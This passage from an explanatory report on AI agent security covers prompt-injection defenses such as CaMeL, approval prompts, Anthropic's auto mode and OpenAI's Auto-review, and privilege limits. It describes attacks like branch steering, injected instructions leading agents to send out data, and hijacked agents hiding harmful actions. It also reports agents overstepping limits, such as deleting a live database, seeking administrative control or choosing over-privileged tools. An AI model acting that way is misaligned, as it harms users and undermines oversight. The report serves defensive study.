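Even a perfect interpreter can't ensure that the data is true. If the meeting notes wrongly say that Bob wanted last year's price list, a correct program will fetch that list, and the policy will allow Bob to receive it. A policy can catch some false data, for example by checking the bank details on an invoice against a list of known suppliers.

A program with branches gives an attacker more ways to influence what it does. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planning model can't see the screen, so its programs need branches for whatever might appear there. They contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches on average, compared with about five and four for AgentDojo tasks. The resulting agent kept at most 57% of the performance of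 leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks.

Most web pages ask visitors about cookies, so these programs usually include a branch for closing the cookie notice. The researchers showed that an advertisement made to look like a cookie notice could trick the agent into clicking through to an attacker's website. They call this branch steering. The attacker only gave the agent a false reason to take a step that was already in the program.

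Policies help little here because a click, like a terminal command, is ambiguous. A click at the same point on the screen might close a notice or delete a file. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and consulting a second model. They found ways to attack both checks and expect any such defense to work only some of the time.

### Six patterns and what they give up

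CaMeL is one of the more elaborate ways to separate reading from acting. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six such methods, all following the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action.

| Pattern | How it works | What it blocks | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Instructions in the results | Discussing or reacting to what it finds |
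| Plan-then-execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads any results | Extra tool calls | Changing its plan when it learns something |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | One document affecting how the agent handles another | Comparing documents or passing on free text |
| Dual LLM | A quarantined model reads, and a privileged model acts | Strangers' text reaching the model with tools | Letting the planner read what it works with |
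| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models, as in CaMeL | Extra steps | Steps the program did not foresee |
| Context-minimization | The software removes the user's message before the model writes its reply | Some attempts by the user to manipulate the reply | Replies that reflect exactly what the user wrote |

An attacker who can't add a step to an agent's plan may still be able to change the data used in one. For example, if Ana asks her assistant to email today's schedule to her boss, a plan written in advance fixes the recipient, but a malicious calendar entry can change the text of the email. With map-reduce, an attacker can write a file that is counted as an invoice, but they could also do this by sending a fake invoice.

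Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable safety guarantees with the current kind of language model. They recommend choosing a design pattern to suit the task. A résumé screener can use map-reduce because it can judge each applicant separately. A booking assistant needs a pattern with a quarantined model because it has to carry details from one website to another.

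### When the user is the attacker

Most of these designs protect an honest user from dishonest strangers. Willison's two-model design, FIDES and CaMeL all treat the user's messages as trusted. This is reasonable for Ana's assistant, as long as she doesn't paste in text from elsewhere, but a public chatbot has to take instructions from anyone who opens the chat window.

Suppose the retailer rebuilt its support agent on CaMeL, and an impostor asked it to change the email address on a stranger's account. The privileged model would treat the request as legitimate and write a one-line program to carry it out. Because the account number and the new address both came from the user, the interpreter would label them as trusted, and a policy that checked only for untrusted data would allow the change. An address tool that took the account from the login session would stop the impostor.

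Two of the six patterns help against a hostile user, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend both for customer service. With the action-selector, a customer can only get the chatbot to choose from its list of actions, which might include linking to the last order or to the page for changing a password. Context-minimization limits what the customer can get the chatbot to say. In their example, someone asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and tries to talk it into a huge discount. The chatbot turns the request into a database search for current offers, and the software deletes the customer's message before the model writes its answer, so the model sees the dealer's real prices but not the argument for a discount.

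The retailer's agent may face both kinds of attacker if it uses product reviews to answer questions and also changes addresses. In addition to the login check, it then needs a quarantined model to read the reviews, so that a reviewer can't open the address form in another customer's chat. A dishonest reviewer could still mislead that customer about a product, for example by calling a noisy kettle quiet.

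## Do approval prompts and automatic guards make broad access safe?

Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, use one model both to read whatever the task requires and to issue commands, whereas CaMeL separates the two. These agents often run commands with much of their user's access. Before a risky command runs, either a person approves it or a guard, usually a second model, decides in the person's place.

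### What people do with permission prompts

Anthropic designed Claude Code to ask its user before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A later Anthropic article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports 97%.

A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. If 97 requests in 100 are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97 of them. Anthropic suspects that many users click by reflex, noting that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. But people may reject a plan because they prefer a different one, which is seldom a reason to refuse a single command.

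A better test is to plant a dangerous request and see who refuses it. Anthropic had a research vendor do this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command that could not run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

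The testers had no code of their own to lose, so people working on their company's database might be more careful. Anthropic also sells the automatic alternative. Still, the decline fits the usual account of approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts because almost all of them are harmless.

Many users also turn the prompts off. By June 2026, 62% had either disabled permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for terminal commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks disabled.

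Experienced users seem to stop approving each step and watch for trouble instead. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), a summary of an Anthropic study, reports that new users let Claude work without asking in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had used it at least 750 times. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. This kind of supervision can work well when mistakes are reversible, but interrupting an agent doesn't undo an email it has already sent.

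### What the approver can see

Even an attentive person can judge only what appears on the screen, and an agent under an attacker's control may write part of it. Participants in the Arena competition got agents to hide harmful actions from users thousands of times. The competition tested reports written after the action, but the same model often explains an action before asking permission. A hijacked agent could therefore describe an upload of customer records as a routine backup.

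Software can help by showing the exact command instead of the model's description, but only if the reader can tell what the command will do. That is hard with a long script and easy with a request to change one email address.

Suppose the retailer had a clerk approve every address change its support agent proposed. The clerk would see an account, a new address and perhaps the agent's statement that the customer had proved their identity, but couldn't tell from these whether the customer was the owner or an impostor. In the confirmation version of the agent, the approval request goes to the address on file, so the person who receives it usually knows whether they asked for the change. They also get such messages rarely enough to read them.

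### How Anthropic's two layers work

In August 2026 Anthropic made a guard called auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. It announced in October that most of its Claude apps would follow. Auto mode has two layers, one for what the agent reads and one for what it does.

The first layer is a probe, a classifier that scans files, web pages and other tool results before they reach the agent. If something looks like an injected instruction, the probe adds a warning. The agent still reads the suspicious text, so the protection depends on whether the agent heeds the warning.

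The second layer decides whether a tool call may run. Auto mode automatically allows some actions, such as reading files and editing those in the project folder. It sends terminal commands, web requests and most other actions to a classifier, which was Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Anthropic's original design. The classifier first makes a quick decision that leans toward blocking. If it decides to block, it evaluates the action again, reasoning at length. It applies more than 20 rules, such as those against mass deletion and sending out internal data, and judges whether the user authorized the action.

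The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent cannot use them to get an action approved. It removes the tool results because they can contain hostile text. If text on a web page leads the agent to try to send passwords to an outside server, the classifier does not receive that text. It receives only the attempted tool call and the user's messages, which did not request it.

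When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If no user is present, it ends the session, which limits how often a hijacked agent can retry.

OpenAI's equivalent for Codex is Auto-review. Most commands run inside a sandbox without review, and a separate agent approves or denies any command that would cross the sandbox's boundary. OpenAI reports that sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often than under manual approval.

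### How many attacks still succeed

Gray Swan also ran its coding test with the probes on but without the action classifier, making 200 attempts per scenario. The table shows the results for its two trained attackers. The last column gives the reduction in successful attempts compared with the same model without probes.

| Model | First attacker: attempts | First attacker: scenarios | Stronger attacker: attempts | Stronger attacker: scenarios | Reduction, stronger attacker |
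|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 | 77% |
| Fable 5 | 2.42% | 20 of 40 | 34.09% | 39 of 40 | 61% |
| Opus 5 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 | 18.21% | 40 of 40 | 80% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 | 15.76% | 35 of 40 | 19% |

For Fable 5.1, the probes cut the first attacker's success rate from 9.26% to 2.05% of attempts, and the number of scenarios with at least one success from 31 to 18. The stronger attacker's rate fell from 56.87% by almost the same proportion, but with 200 chances it still succeeded in nearly every scenario (36, down from 38). Probes therefore help most when an attacker has few chances. VentureBeat reported a similar pattern for the older Opus 4.6 when it operated a computer through its screen. Within 200 attempts, attacks succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them.

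The results with both layers are much better. The Decoder noted that when Anthropic released Opus 5, no attack on it succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with auto mode on. In the later test with 110 browser scenarios, auto mode cut the attack success rate against Opus 5 from 2.09% to zero. Anthropic also recorded zero for Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5. One attack succeeded against Fable 5, after an older model had taken over from it.

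Even if every attack in *n* independent trials fails, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence, which is 2.3% for 129 scenarios. This calculation also assumes that future attacks resemble those in the test. The 110-scenario test reused attacks on an older model, and nobody revised them to get past auto mode. These tests don't show how the full system would do against an attacker trained like Gray Swan's.

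Anthropic also commissioned a test from an outside company, Trajectory Labs, which made ten attempts at each of 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review succeeded 5.83% of the time.

Anthropic presents this as evidence for auto mode, but its newest models did almost as well without it. Only 0.09% of attacks succeeded when the models ran with no permission checks. This is good evidence that the models resist attacks, but it left auto mode so little to stop that the test is weak evidence for the guard. The test shows more about OpenAI's guard, Auto-review, because 19.03% of attacks succeeded when GPT-5.6 Sol had full access. Auto-review apparently prevented about two-thirds of those. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic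 published the results, and has since replaced the model too.

The clearest evidence that guards themselves have improved comes from November 2025, when Anthropic tested the same models with old and new safeguards in its browser extension. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time without safeguards, 7.6% with the old ones and 1.4% with the new ones. The three other models showed similar drops. Anthropic wrote that a 1% success rate still represented "meaningful risk".

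### Missed and wrongly blocked actions

A guard can fail by letting a dangerous action through or by blocking a harmless one, and reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, the classifier's quick first decision would have wrongly blocked 8.5%, and the second look reduced this to 0.4%. But on a set of real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, the second look raised the share that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

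Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number", but it comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

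Auto mode later blocked 89% of the planted commands in the experiment with 1,053 testers. In another later test, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Auto mode missed 12% of them at first, and 7% after Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the code and systems it was protecting. Some of the attacks in the second round were new to Anthropic, so the improvement is less likely to have come from memorizing examples.

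For Auto-review, OpenAI measured approvals on its employees' real work and tested safety on partly synthetic cases. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Vaughan, 2026) repeats OpenAI's detection rates, and the table below gives them as rates of missed actions.

Auto mode did worst in a stress test described in BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* The test deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets next to each other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 253 actions, and auto mode stopped only 27 of the 142 that went too far.

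| Guard | Dangerous actions tested | Missed | Harmless actions wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, original | 52 real cases of overreach | 17% | 0.4% |
| Auto mode, original | 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 5.7% | 0.4% |
| Auto mode, 2026 experiment | 1,053 planted commands | 11% | Not given |
| Auto mode, after changes | Apollo's synthetic attacks | 7% | Not given |
| Auto mode, stress test | 142 cases of overreach | 81% | 19.8% |
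| Auto-review | Synthetic cases of overreach | 9.7% | About 0.9% |
| Auto-review | Prompt injections | 0.7% | About 0.9% |

(OpenAI's 0.9% is the share of boundary-crossing actions that Auto-review refused although users had approved them. Some of those refusals may have been right.)

The stress test's 81% miss rate and Anthropic's 17% can both be correct, because they come from different mixes of cases. Obvious dangers are easy to catch, but the stress test consisted largely of borderline cases. An operator can't apply either figure to its own agent without knowing which kind of case that agent will produce.

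The same caution applies to OpenAI's 0.7% figure. In the Trajectory Labs test, nearly a third as many attacks succeeded with Auto-review as without it. That test used different attacks, and some harmful actions in the browser may never have reached the reviewer.

### Do the layers add up?

Anthropic argues that an attack has to evade the probe, take control of the agent and then produce an action that the classifier classifies as safe and wanted. Suppose 1% of attacks would take control of the agent, the probe fails to stop one in five of those, and the classifier misses one in ten of the attacks that get past the probe. Then one attack in 5,000 succeeds.

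That calculation should use the share of attacks the probe misses among those good enough to fool the agent, which may also be the hardest to detect. In Gray Swan's results, the probes prevented 80% of the stronger attacker's successes against Opus 5. The same reduction for Sonnet 5 would have lowered the attack success rate to about 4%, but it fell only to 15.76%. The attacks that fool Sonnet 5 may be harder to detect, or Sonnet 5 may respond less to the warnings.

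Adding a person may help little for the same reason. In the experiment with planted commands, auto mode missed 116, and the testers refused only six of those, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Critics object to having one model guard another. The security company Backslash Security accepts that auto mode is almost certainly better than a person who approves 93% of requests, but calls that a low bar. Willison (2026, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*) also prefers auto mode to constant prompts, but notes that 11% of the planted commands would still have run. He wants more independent confirmation of the injection results and would rather keep agents away from data and tools that can cause harm. Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack that got past auto mode about 80% of the time (Willison, 2026, *Breaking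 Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*).

Rehberger's report is one researcher's claim about one attack, so it doesn't show how often attacks succeed in general. But Rehberger was trying to beat auto mode itself, so the report offers a kind of evidence that the tests with borrowed attacks could not.

The critics are right that a learned guard offers no guarantee. The developers agree, and OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation acknowledges this about its own guard. The claim that a guard shares the agent's weakness is only partly true of auto mode. Its classifier is a language model and can misjudge an action, but it does not read the web page or email that fooled the agent, so an attacker has less direct influence over it. The attacker may still have chosen the action it reviews.

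The case for guards is strongest for accidents in ordinary work. Inside Anthropic, auto mode stopped Claude from shutting down processes across about two thousand units of a computing cluster, and from giving itself full administrative control when the user had asked for read-only access to billing. Anthropic also examined coding sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleted production data, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain some of the gap. The figures don't cover sessions that were never flagged.

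Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. Its experiment gives little reason to think routinely clicking "approve" is enough. Reviewers would need enough time, and few enough requests, to study each change.

Auto mode would be a poor fit for the retailer's support agent for the same reason as CaMeL. Auto mode's classifier treats the user's messages as evidence of what the agent may do, so it would count an impostor's request as permission.

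## How much privilege should an agent be given?

A guard such as auto mode allows or blocks each action an agent tries to take with the powers it already has. The retailer can also decide in advance which powers to give its agent. Researchers, companies and governments have published rules for this decision, but the rules sometimes lead to different decisions for the same agent.

### Four rules and three agents

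Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, advises preventing data theft by removing at least one of three things from an agent: access to private data, exposure to text from strangers or a way to send information out. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison writes that the outgoing channel is usually the easiest to remove. The advice is partly for users, who can combine all three themselves by connecting tools from several suppliers.

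Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the idea. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three must be supervised, through human approval or another reliable check. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the inclusion of actions that change something, because the trifecta covers only data theft. It would not cover an agent that cancels a customer's orders on a stranger's instructions, since no data is leaked.

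David C recommends a rule from a conversation on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. A company wouldn't let a random outsider use its internal tools, so a model that reads outsiders' emails shouldn't have those tools either.

OWASP, which publishes security guides for developers, uses the term "excessive agency" for an agent with more functions, permissions or independence than its job requires. Avoiding it means applying least privilege and also limiting what the agent may do unasked. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) lists excessive agency among the failures companies should test for. It also proposes measuring the "maximum completed effect", the most serious outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else has to make a decision.

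The table applies the four rules to three agents: the retailer's support agent, which reads product reviews and changes addresses; Ana's email assistant; and a coding agent that works on private code and reads the web.

| Rule | Support agent | Email assistant | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal trifecta | Remove outside links and images from replies | Send only to approved recipients | Block the network, or keep secrets out of reach |
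| Rule of Two | Require a reliable check on every address change | Have Ana approve emails to new recipients | Read only material by trusted authors |
| Privileges drop to the author's | Allow changes only to the customer's own account, and none after reading a review | After a stranger's email, open no private files and send nothing in Ana's name | After a stranger's web page, neither read nor change private code |
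| Excessive agency | Provide one narrow tool | Write drafts only, unless the job includes sending | Propose changes without merging them |

The trifecta does not cover the support agent's address tool, which is the retailer's most dangerous one, but the Rule of Two does. Meta published the rule in October 2025, before announcing its account-recovery assistant. That assistant had all three properties, so under Meta's own rule it needed a reliable check, and the one it had apparently did not work. Engineers can use such a rule to decide where a check belongs, but they still have to test the check.

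Meta also describes a public travel assistant that searches the web and asks for human confirmation before it books or pays. The confirmation step protects travelers from hostile web pages, but not from an impostor, who would confirm the request. David C's rule handles impostors better. Someone who hasn't logged in has no authority over any account, so neither does a model reading that person's messages.

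OpenAI's guide gives an example of a coding agent with a small maximum completed effect. A developer asks the agent to fix a bug in private code. The agent may read the code, run approved tests and open a draft of the change, but it can't deploy it. If the code contains instructions for the agent to install an unapproved package and disable a security test, other controls should block those changes, and the worst result is wasted time and a bad proposal.

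### Where the rules disagree

The Rule of Two permits an agent to read strangers' text and change things as long as it has no access to sensitive systems or private data. Willison soon updated his post to object that this combination can still do harm. For example, an agent that reads reviews and updates a retailer's public price list has no secrets to leak, but a reviewer might get it to price every kettle at a dollar. Meta could reply that a price list is a sensitive system, but then almost anything worth changing would be sensitive, and the rule would lose much of its simplicity.

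David C's rule is sometimes stricter than necessary. Suppose Ana's assistant can read a stranger's email and her private files but can only show its answers on her screen. The trifecta and the Rule of Two both allow this because the assistant can't send the files to anyone, but David C's rule forbids it because the stranger could not have opened those files. Taken literally, the rule would make the assistant useless after the first email unless a separate model without tools read the emails, as in CaMeL.

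Neither the trifecta nor the Rule of Two helps much when there is no attacker. Replit's agent deleted a live database even though no outside text had misled it. Meta acknowledges that the Rule of Two does not cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and calls it a supplement to least privilege.

In a March 2026 letter to NIST, Anthropic gives more examples of harm without an attacker. A user asks an agent to delete emails from last month and from a certain person, meaning only those that fit both criteria, but the agent deletes every email that fits either. Another agent, barred from the personnel system, works out salaries from budgets and job offers in shared storage. Narrower permissions would limit the damage in the email case but are harder to design for the salary case, because the agent had permission to read every document it used.

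The rules also differ in how much they rely on people. The Rule of Two allows all three properties if a human approves the agent's actions. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command, so an operator could follow the rule and still gain little protection. Meta itself warns that users may approve actions without checking them.

If the retailer could follow only one rule for its support agent, David C's would be best, because that rule depends on who is asking. For the coding agent, it is more practical to keep the largest effect it can complete small, since programmers constantly need to read code and documentation written by strangers.

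### What governments advise

The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, which CISA (2026) announced on May 1, warns about broad access and sensitive tasks, but much of its detailed advice is about giving agents more power gradually. It recommends that organizations start with little access and extend it in stages, using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or reduce it. Agents should never change their own privileges, and in uncertain situations they should stop and pass the decision to a person.

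The guidance also recommends that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that a person approve high-stakes actions as well. This is hard to reconcile with its advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks. The agencies may expect organizations to ignore that limit, or may regard it as a starting point.

The guidance also warns that an attacker who takes over a trusted agent may be hard to detect. In its example, an attacker uses a purchasing agent's excess privileges to change contracts and approve payments, and the logs show only a trusted agent's actions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all, because a company may be able to simplify or drop the task.

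In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) similarly advised individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to have a person review the agents' actions. Most people would call their inbox sensitive, so this advice would rule out most email assistants.

In the United States, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked companies and others for their views on agent security. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that agents bring new threats, that worry about security is holding back adoption, and that established security principles still apply but need adapting. The commenters also asked the government for guidance on implementation. Their agreement is too general to help the retailer decide about its address tool.

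### Do agents use more privilege than they need?

There seems to be no good public measure of how much access deployed agents have, so the available evidence is indirect. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), a user study, found that people still grant more permissions than necessary, as they long have with other software. Participants became less willing to grant permissions after an agent made mistakes. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that they tended to offer AI guardrails as the only alternative to constant permission requests, and that users could not always control those guardrails.

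*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on what agents do when they have a choice of tools. It introduces ToolPrivBench, a simulated test of 544 tasks. Each task comes with six tools that can complete it, three of which have more power than the task needs. In one task, the agent has to record that an employee has a new manager. It can use the normal personnel system, which validates the change and notifies people, or write directly to the employee database and bypass those checks.

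Each of the weaker tools returns a temporary error the first time the agent calls it. The agent can then retry, switch to another weak tool or use a stronger one. Yang and colleagues counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a stronger tool within five turns and had not yet tried a weaker one that could do the job.

Six of the eleven models used a stronger tool than they needed in more than 30% of tasks. The small open models had the highest rates, with 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and 55.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. GPT-5.2 picked a stronger tool immediately in five tasks, after trying one weaker tool in another 13, and after trying two in 35. Most of its unnecessary uses of stronger tools therefore followed errors unrelated to its permissions.

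These rates describe agents that keep running into errors, so they probably overstate the problem in ordinary use. The models are also no longer the newest. But the tests involved no attacker, and real systems do return temporary errors, so an agent can use an administrator's tool just because the ordinary one timed out.

*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) used the same tasks and eight models, and added a note to each tool's description giving its type of access and a privilege rating from 1 to 10. These notes reduced over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, which halved the rate for the model that improved most. Notes about response time in the same format did not help, so the improvement seems to have come from the information about privilege.

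With most models, though, the labels alone mainly led the agent to try all the weaker tools before using a stronger one. The original benchmark does not count using a stronger tool at that point as over-privileged, although every weaker tool would have worked on a second call. Parkinson and colleagues therefore also counted how often agents finished without any stronger tool. That share rose from 18.8% to 51.1% in the most successful setup, which combined labels with an instruction to use the least privilege necessary. In nearly half the tasks, the agent still used a stronger tool or failed to finish.

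Parkinson and colleagues conclude that labels complement enforcement but can't replace it. For the retailer, leaving the administrator's tool unconnected is simpler than labeling it, and the agent then can't choose that tool no matter how many errors occur.

### What one set of restrictions cost

Restricting an agent's privileges is worthwhile only if the agent can still do its job. Qishuai Jing, an independent researcher, measured this trade-off between restriction and usefulness in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, for an agent that runs commands on a Windows computer.

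The design splits the work among four roles. A planner proposes an action, and a gate outside the model applies a fixed policy to allow it, refuse it or ask for human approval. An executor runs only what the gate has cleared, and an auditor reviews the log. The planner can submit ordinary command text or a structured request that names the operation and its exact target. The structured request is easier for the gate to check.

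Each approval covers only the exact contents of the file that will run, and can be used only once. Jing added both limits after tests showed they were needed. In an earlier version, two of seven attempts to change a file after its approval deleted a decoy.

The benchmark has 313 cases, including 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations and 122 disguised ones. The others test tampering with approvals and whether the system refuses actions when part of it breaks. The table shows the results for the ordinary tasks and for the 117 disguised attacks that could run.

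| Configuration | Attacks permitted | Ordinary tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 115 (98.3%) | 0 |
| Gate that reads command text | 51 (43.6%) | 0 |
| All four roles | 36 (30.8%) | 0 |
| All four roles and a sandbox | 9 (7.7%) | 6 (11.1%) |

The sandbox stopped 27 of the 36 attacks that the four roles had let through. It also caused all the refusals of ordinary tasks, mainly because the gate allowed work in folders that the sandbox did not. Jing recommends making the two sets of permissions match, which might prevent many of these refusals. Because only 54 ordinary tasks were tested, the true refusal rate could plausibly be from 5% to 22%.

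The 7.7% figure comes from a simplified model of the sandbox. When Jing ran attacks in the real sandbox, five of the 66 that gave a usable result took effect (7.6%). The close match is less reassuring because these were not the five attacks the model had predicted would succeed. Only one clearly escaped the sandbox, by deleting a file on another drive. Three others deleted files inside the workspace.

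Jing found four defects in the system, all by running tests rather than reviewing the design. During one run without the sandbox, two test commands reached the live system and deleted a protected file, which Jing restored. A retailer that buys or builds such a gate should therefore attack it before relying on it.

Jing also tested written instructions alone. Three models, each told to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, judged a sample of the cases five times. The test counted a request for confirmation as permission because it assumed that no human was present and the agent would approve its own request. A model could therefore follow its instructions and still be counted as permitting an attack. By majority decision, Claude Opus 5 permitted 53 of 59 disguised attacks, and GPT-6 Astra permitted all 59. The result shows that asking for approval gives no protection unless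 something outside the model blocks the action until approval arrives, but it doesn't show how often these models would run dangerous commands without asking.

The 11.1% performance loss applies to an agent with a terminal, and the loss is much smaller or much larger with other designs. Agents completed slightly more airline tasks with the FORGE monitor than without it, while CaMeL roughly halved the number that GPT-4.1 completed. The retailer's confirmation form should have little effect on performance, because the agent it restricts has only a few jobs.

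Setting narrow permissions also takes work. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that companies settled for granting permissions by job role because nobody could reset a person's access for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out which permissions the task needs when assigning it. The paper finds this approach feasible but not yet ready for deployment.

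Software can also try to predict what each user would permit. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, the predictor was right 94.4% of the time for high-confidence predictions, but only 66.9% of the time for users with no history. The lower accuracy may be good enough for suggesting a setting, but an error rate of one in three is too high for a system that grants access to private records on its own.

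### Why a cap matters more than the success rate

Suppose the retailer's agent can issue refunds, and fraudsters start a thousand conversations with it. If *N* is the number of hostile conversations, *p* the share that succeed and *c* the loss from each success, the expected loss is

*N* × *p* × *c*

At a success rate of 1%, ten of the thousand conversations succeed. If the software caps each refund at $50, the retailer loses $500. If the agent can refund any order and the fraudsters get $6,000 each time, the retailer loses $60,000.

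Now suppose one fraudster finds an attack that always works and shares it with the others.

| Loss per success | 1% succeed | All succeed |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $500 | $50,000 |
| $6,000 | $60,000 | $6 million |

Halving either the success rate or the loss per success halves the expected loss, but the retailer has more control over the loss per success. It sets a $50 cap in ordinary software, and the cap holds however well the attack works. The success rate depends partly on the attackers, and a single discovery shared among them can raise it a hundredfold overnight.

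With the cap, the retailer loses $50,000 even if every attack fools the agent. This is less than the $60,000 it would lose without the cap if the agent resisted 99% of attacks. Reducing the uncapped loss to $500 would require the agent to fail no more than once in 12,000 conversations. GPT-6 Astra came close against OpenAI's automated attacker, failing 0.01% of the time, which would mean an expected loss of $600. But that rate would no longer apply once someone shared a working attack.

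The cap may also reduce the number of attacks. At a 1% success rate, a fraudster makes an average of 50 cents per conversation with the cap and $60 without it. Few people would bother for 50 cents unless they could automate the conversations.

A daily limit on total refunds helps more if an attack spreads. With a limit of $2,000, a thousand successful attacks in one day cost $2,000 instead of $50,000. But fraudsters can use up the day's refunds, leaving genuine customers to wait or speak to staff.

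The cap on each refund also costs the retailer money. If 30 customers a day are owed more than $50 and a clerk spends ten minutes on each case, the retailer pays for five hours of work. It could reasonably choose a higher cap if its ordinary refunds are larger. It could also let the software approve the full amount when the warehouse has scanned the returned item, since a fraudster can't fake that scan in the chat.

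The same reasoning applies to coding agents. Willison recommends that any credentials an agent can see should be for accounts outside the live system, with strict spending limits, so that a thief would gain little by stealing them.

Harm from leaked private data is harder to cap because nobody can reverse a disclosure. OpenAI points out that requiring approval before an agent sends a message does not change the fact that the agent has already read a sensitive record, and that the data may still leave by another permitted route. The nearest equivalent of a refund cap is a limit on how many people's records an agent can reach in one session, which can be one for the support agent.

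### Positions on "never"

Schneier, who takes the most restrictive view of account recovery, expected Meta to block the trick that attackers had used but thought that many others would remain and that nobody could block them as a class. Eight weeks later, Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* that preventing injection is impossible in general but that developers are getting much better at it in specific cases. The two posts are compatible, because a falling rate of successful attacks makes an agent that summarizes web pages safer, but the rate may still be too high where one successful attack means somebody loses an account. Neither of these short posts discusses a chatbot that can only open a form, with ordinary software making the decision.

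David C argues that designers should first limit the damage with safeguards outside the model, and that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. This approach allows the retailer's confirmation form, because a fooled model can do little harm with it, but would probably exclude an agent that decides for itself who owns an account.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* and similar research would allow agents access to sensitive systems if software outside the model checks their actions. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* gives the simplest argument for this approach, that an agent can't misuse a credential it never received, however capable it becomes. The approach is still weak for open-ended work, where nobody can list the permitted actions in advance.

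Many developers and users accept some remaining risk because broad access is so useful. Anthropic told NIST that agents lose much of their value if a person has to approve every action, since that person might as well do the task. It also warned that overly restrictive approaches would deprive the United States of economic benefits. Anthropic sells agents and gains from their wider use, but people who don't sell them accept the risk too. Willison, one of the most persistent critics of agent security, gets "enormous value" from running coding agents with as few restrictions as possible. He is also deeply worried about doing this, and predicted a coding-agent security disaster for 2026.

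OpenAI leaves part of this choice to its users. In June 2026 it released Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which limits the network requests that an injected instruction could use to send data out. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the mode was not meant for everyone because it makes ChatGPT less useful, but that the tradeoff was worthwhile for people at higher risk. Willison praised the design, but inferred from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against determined attackers.

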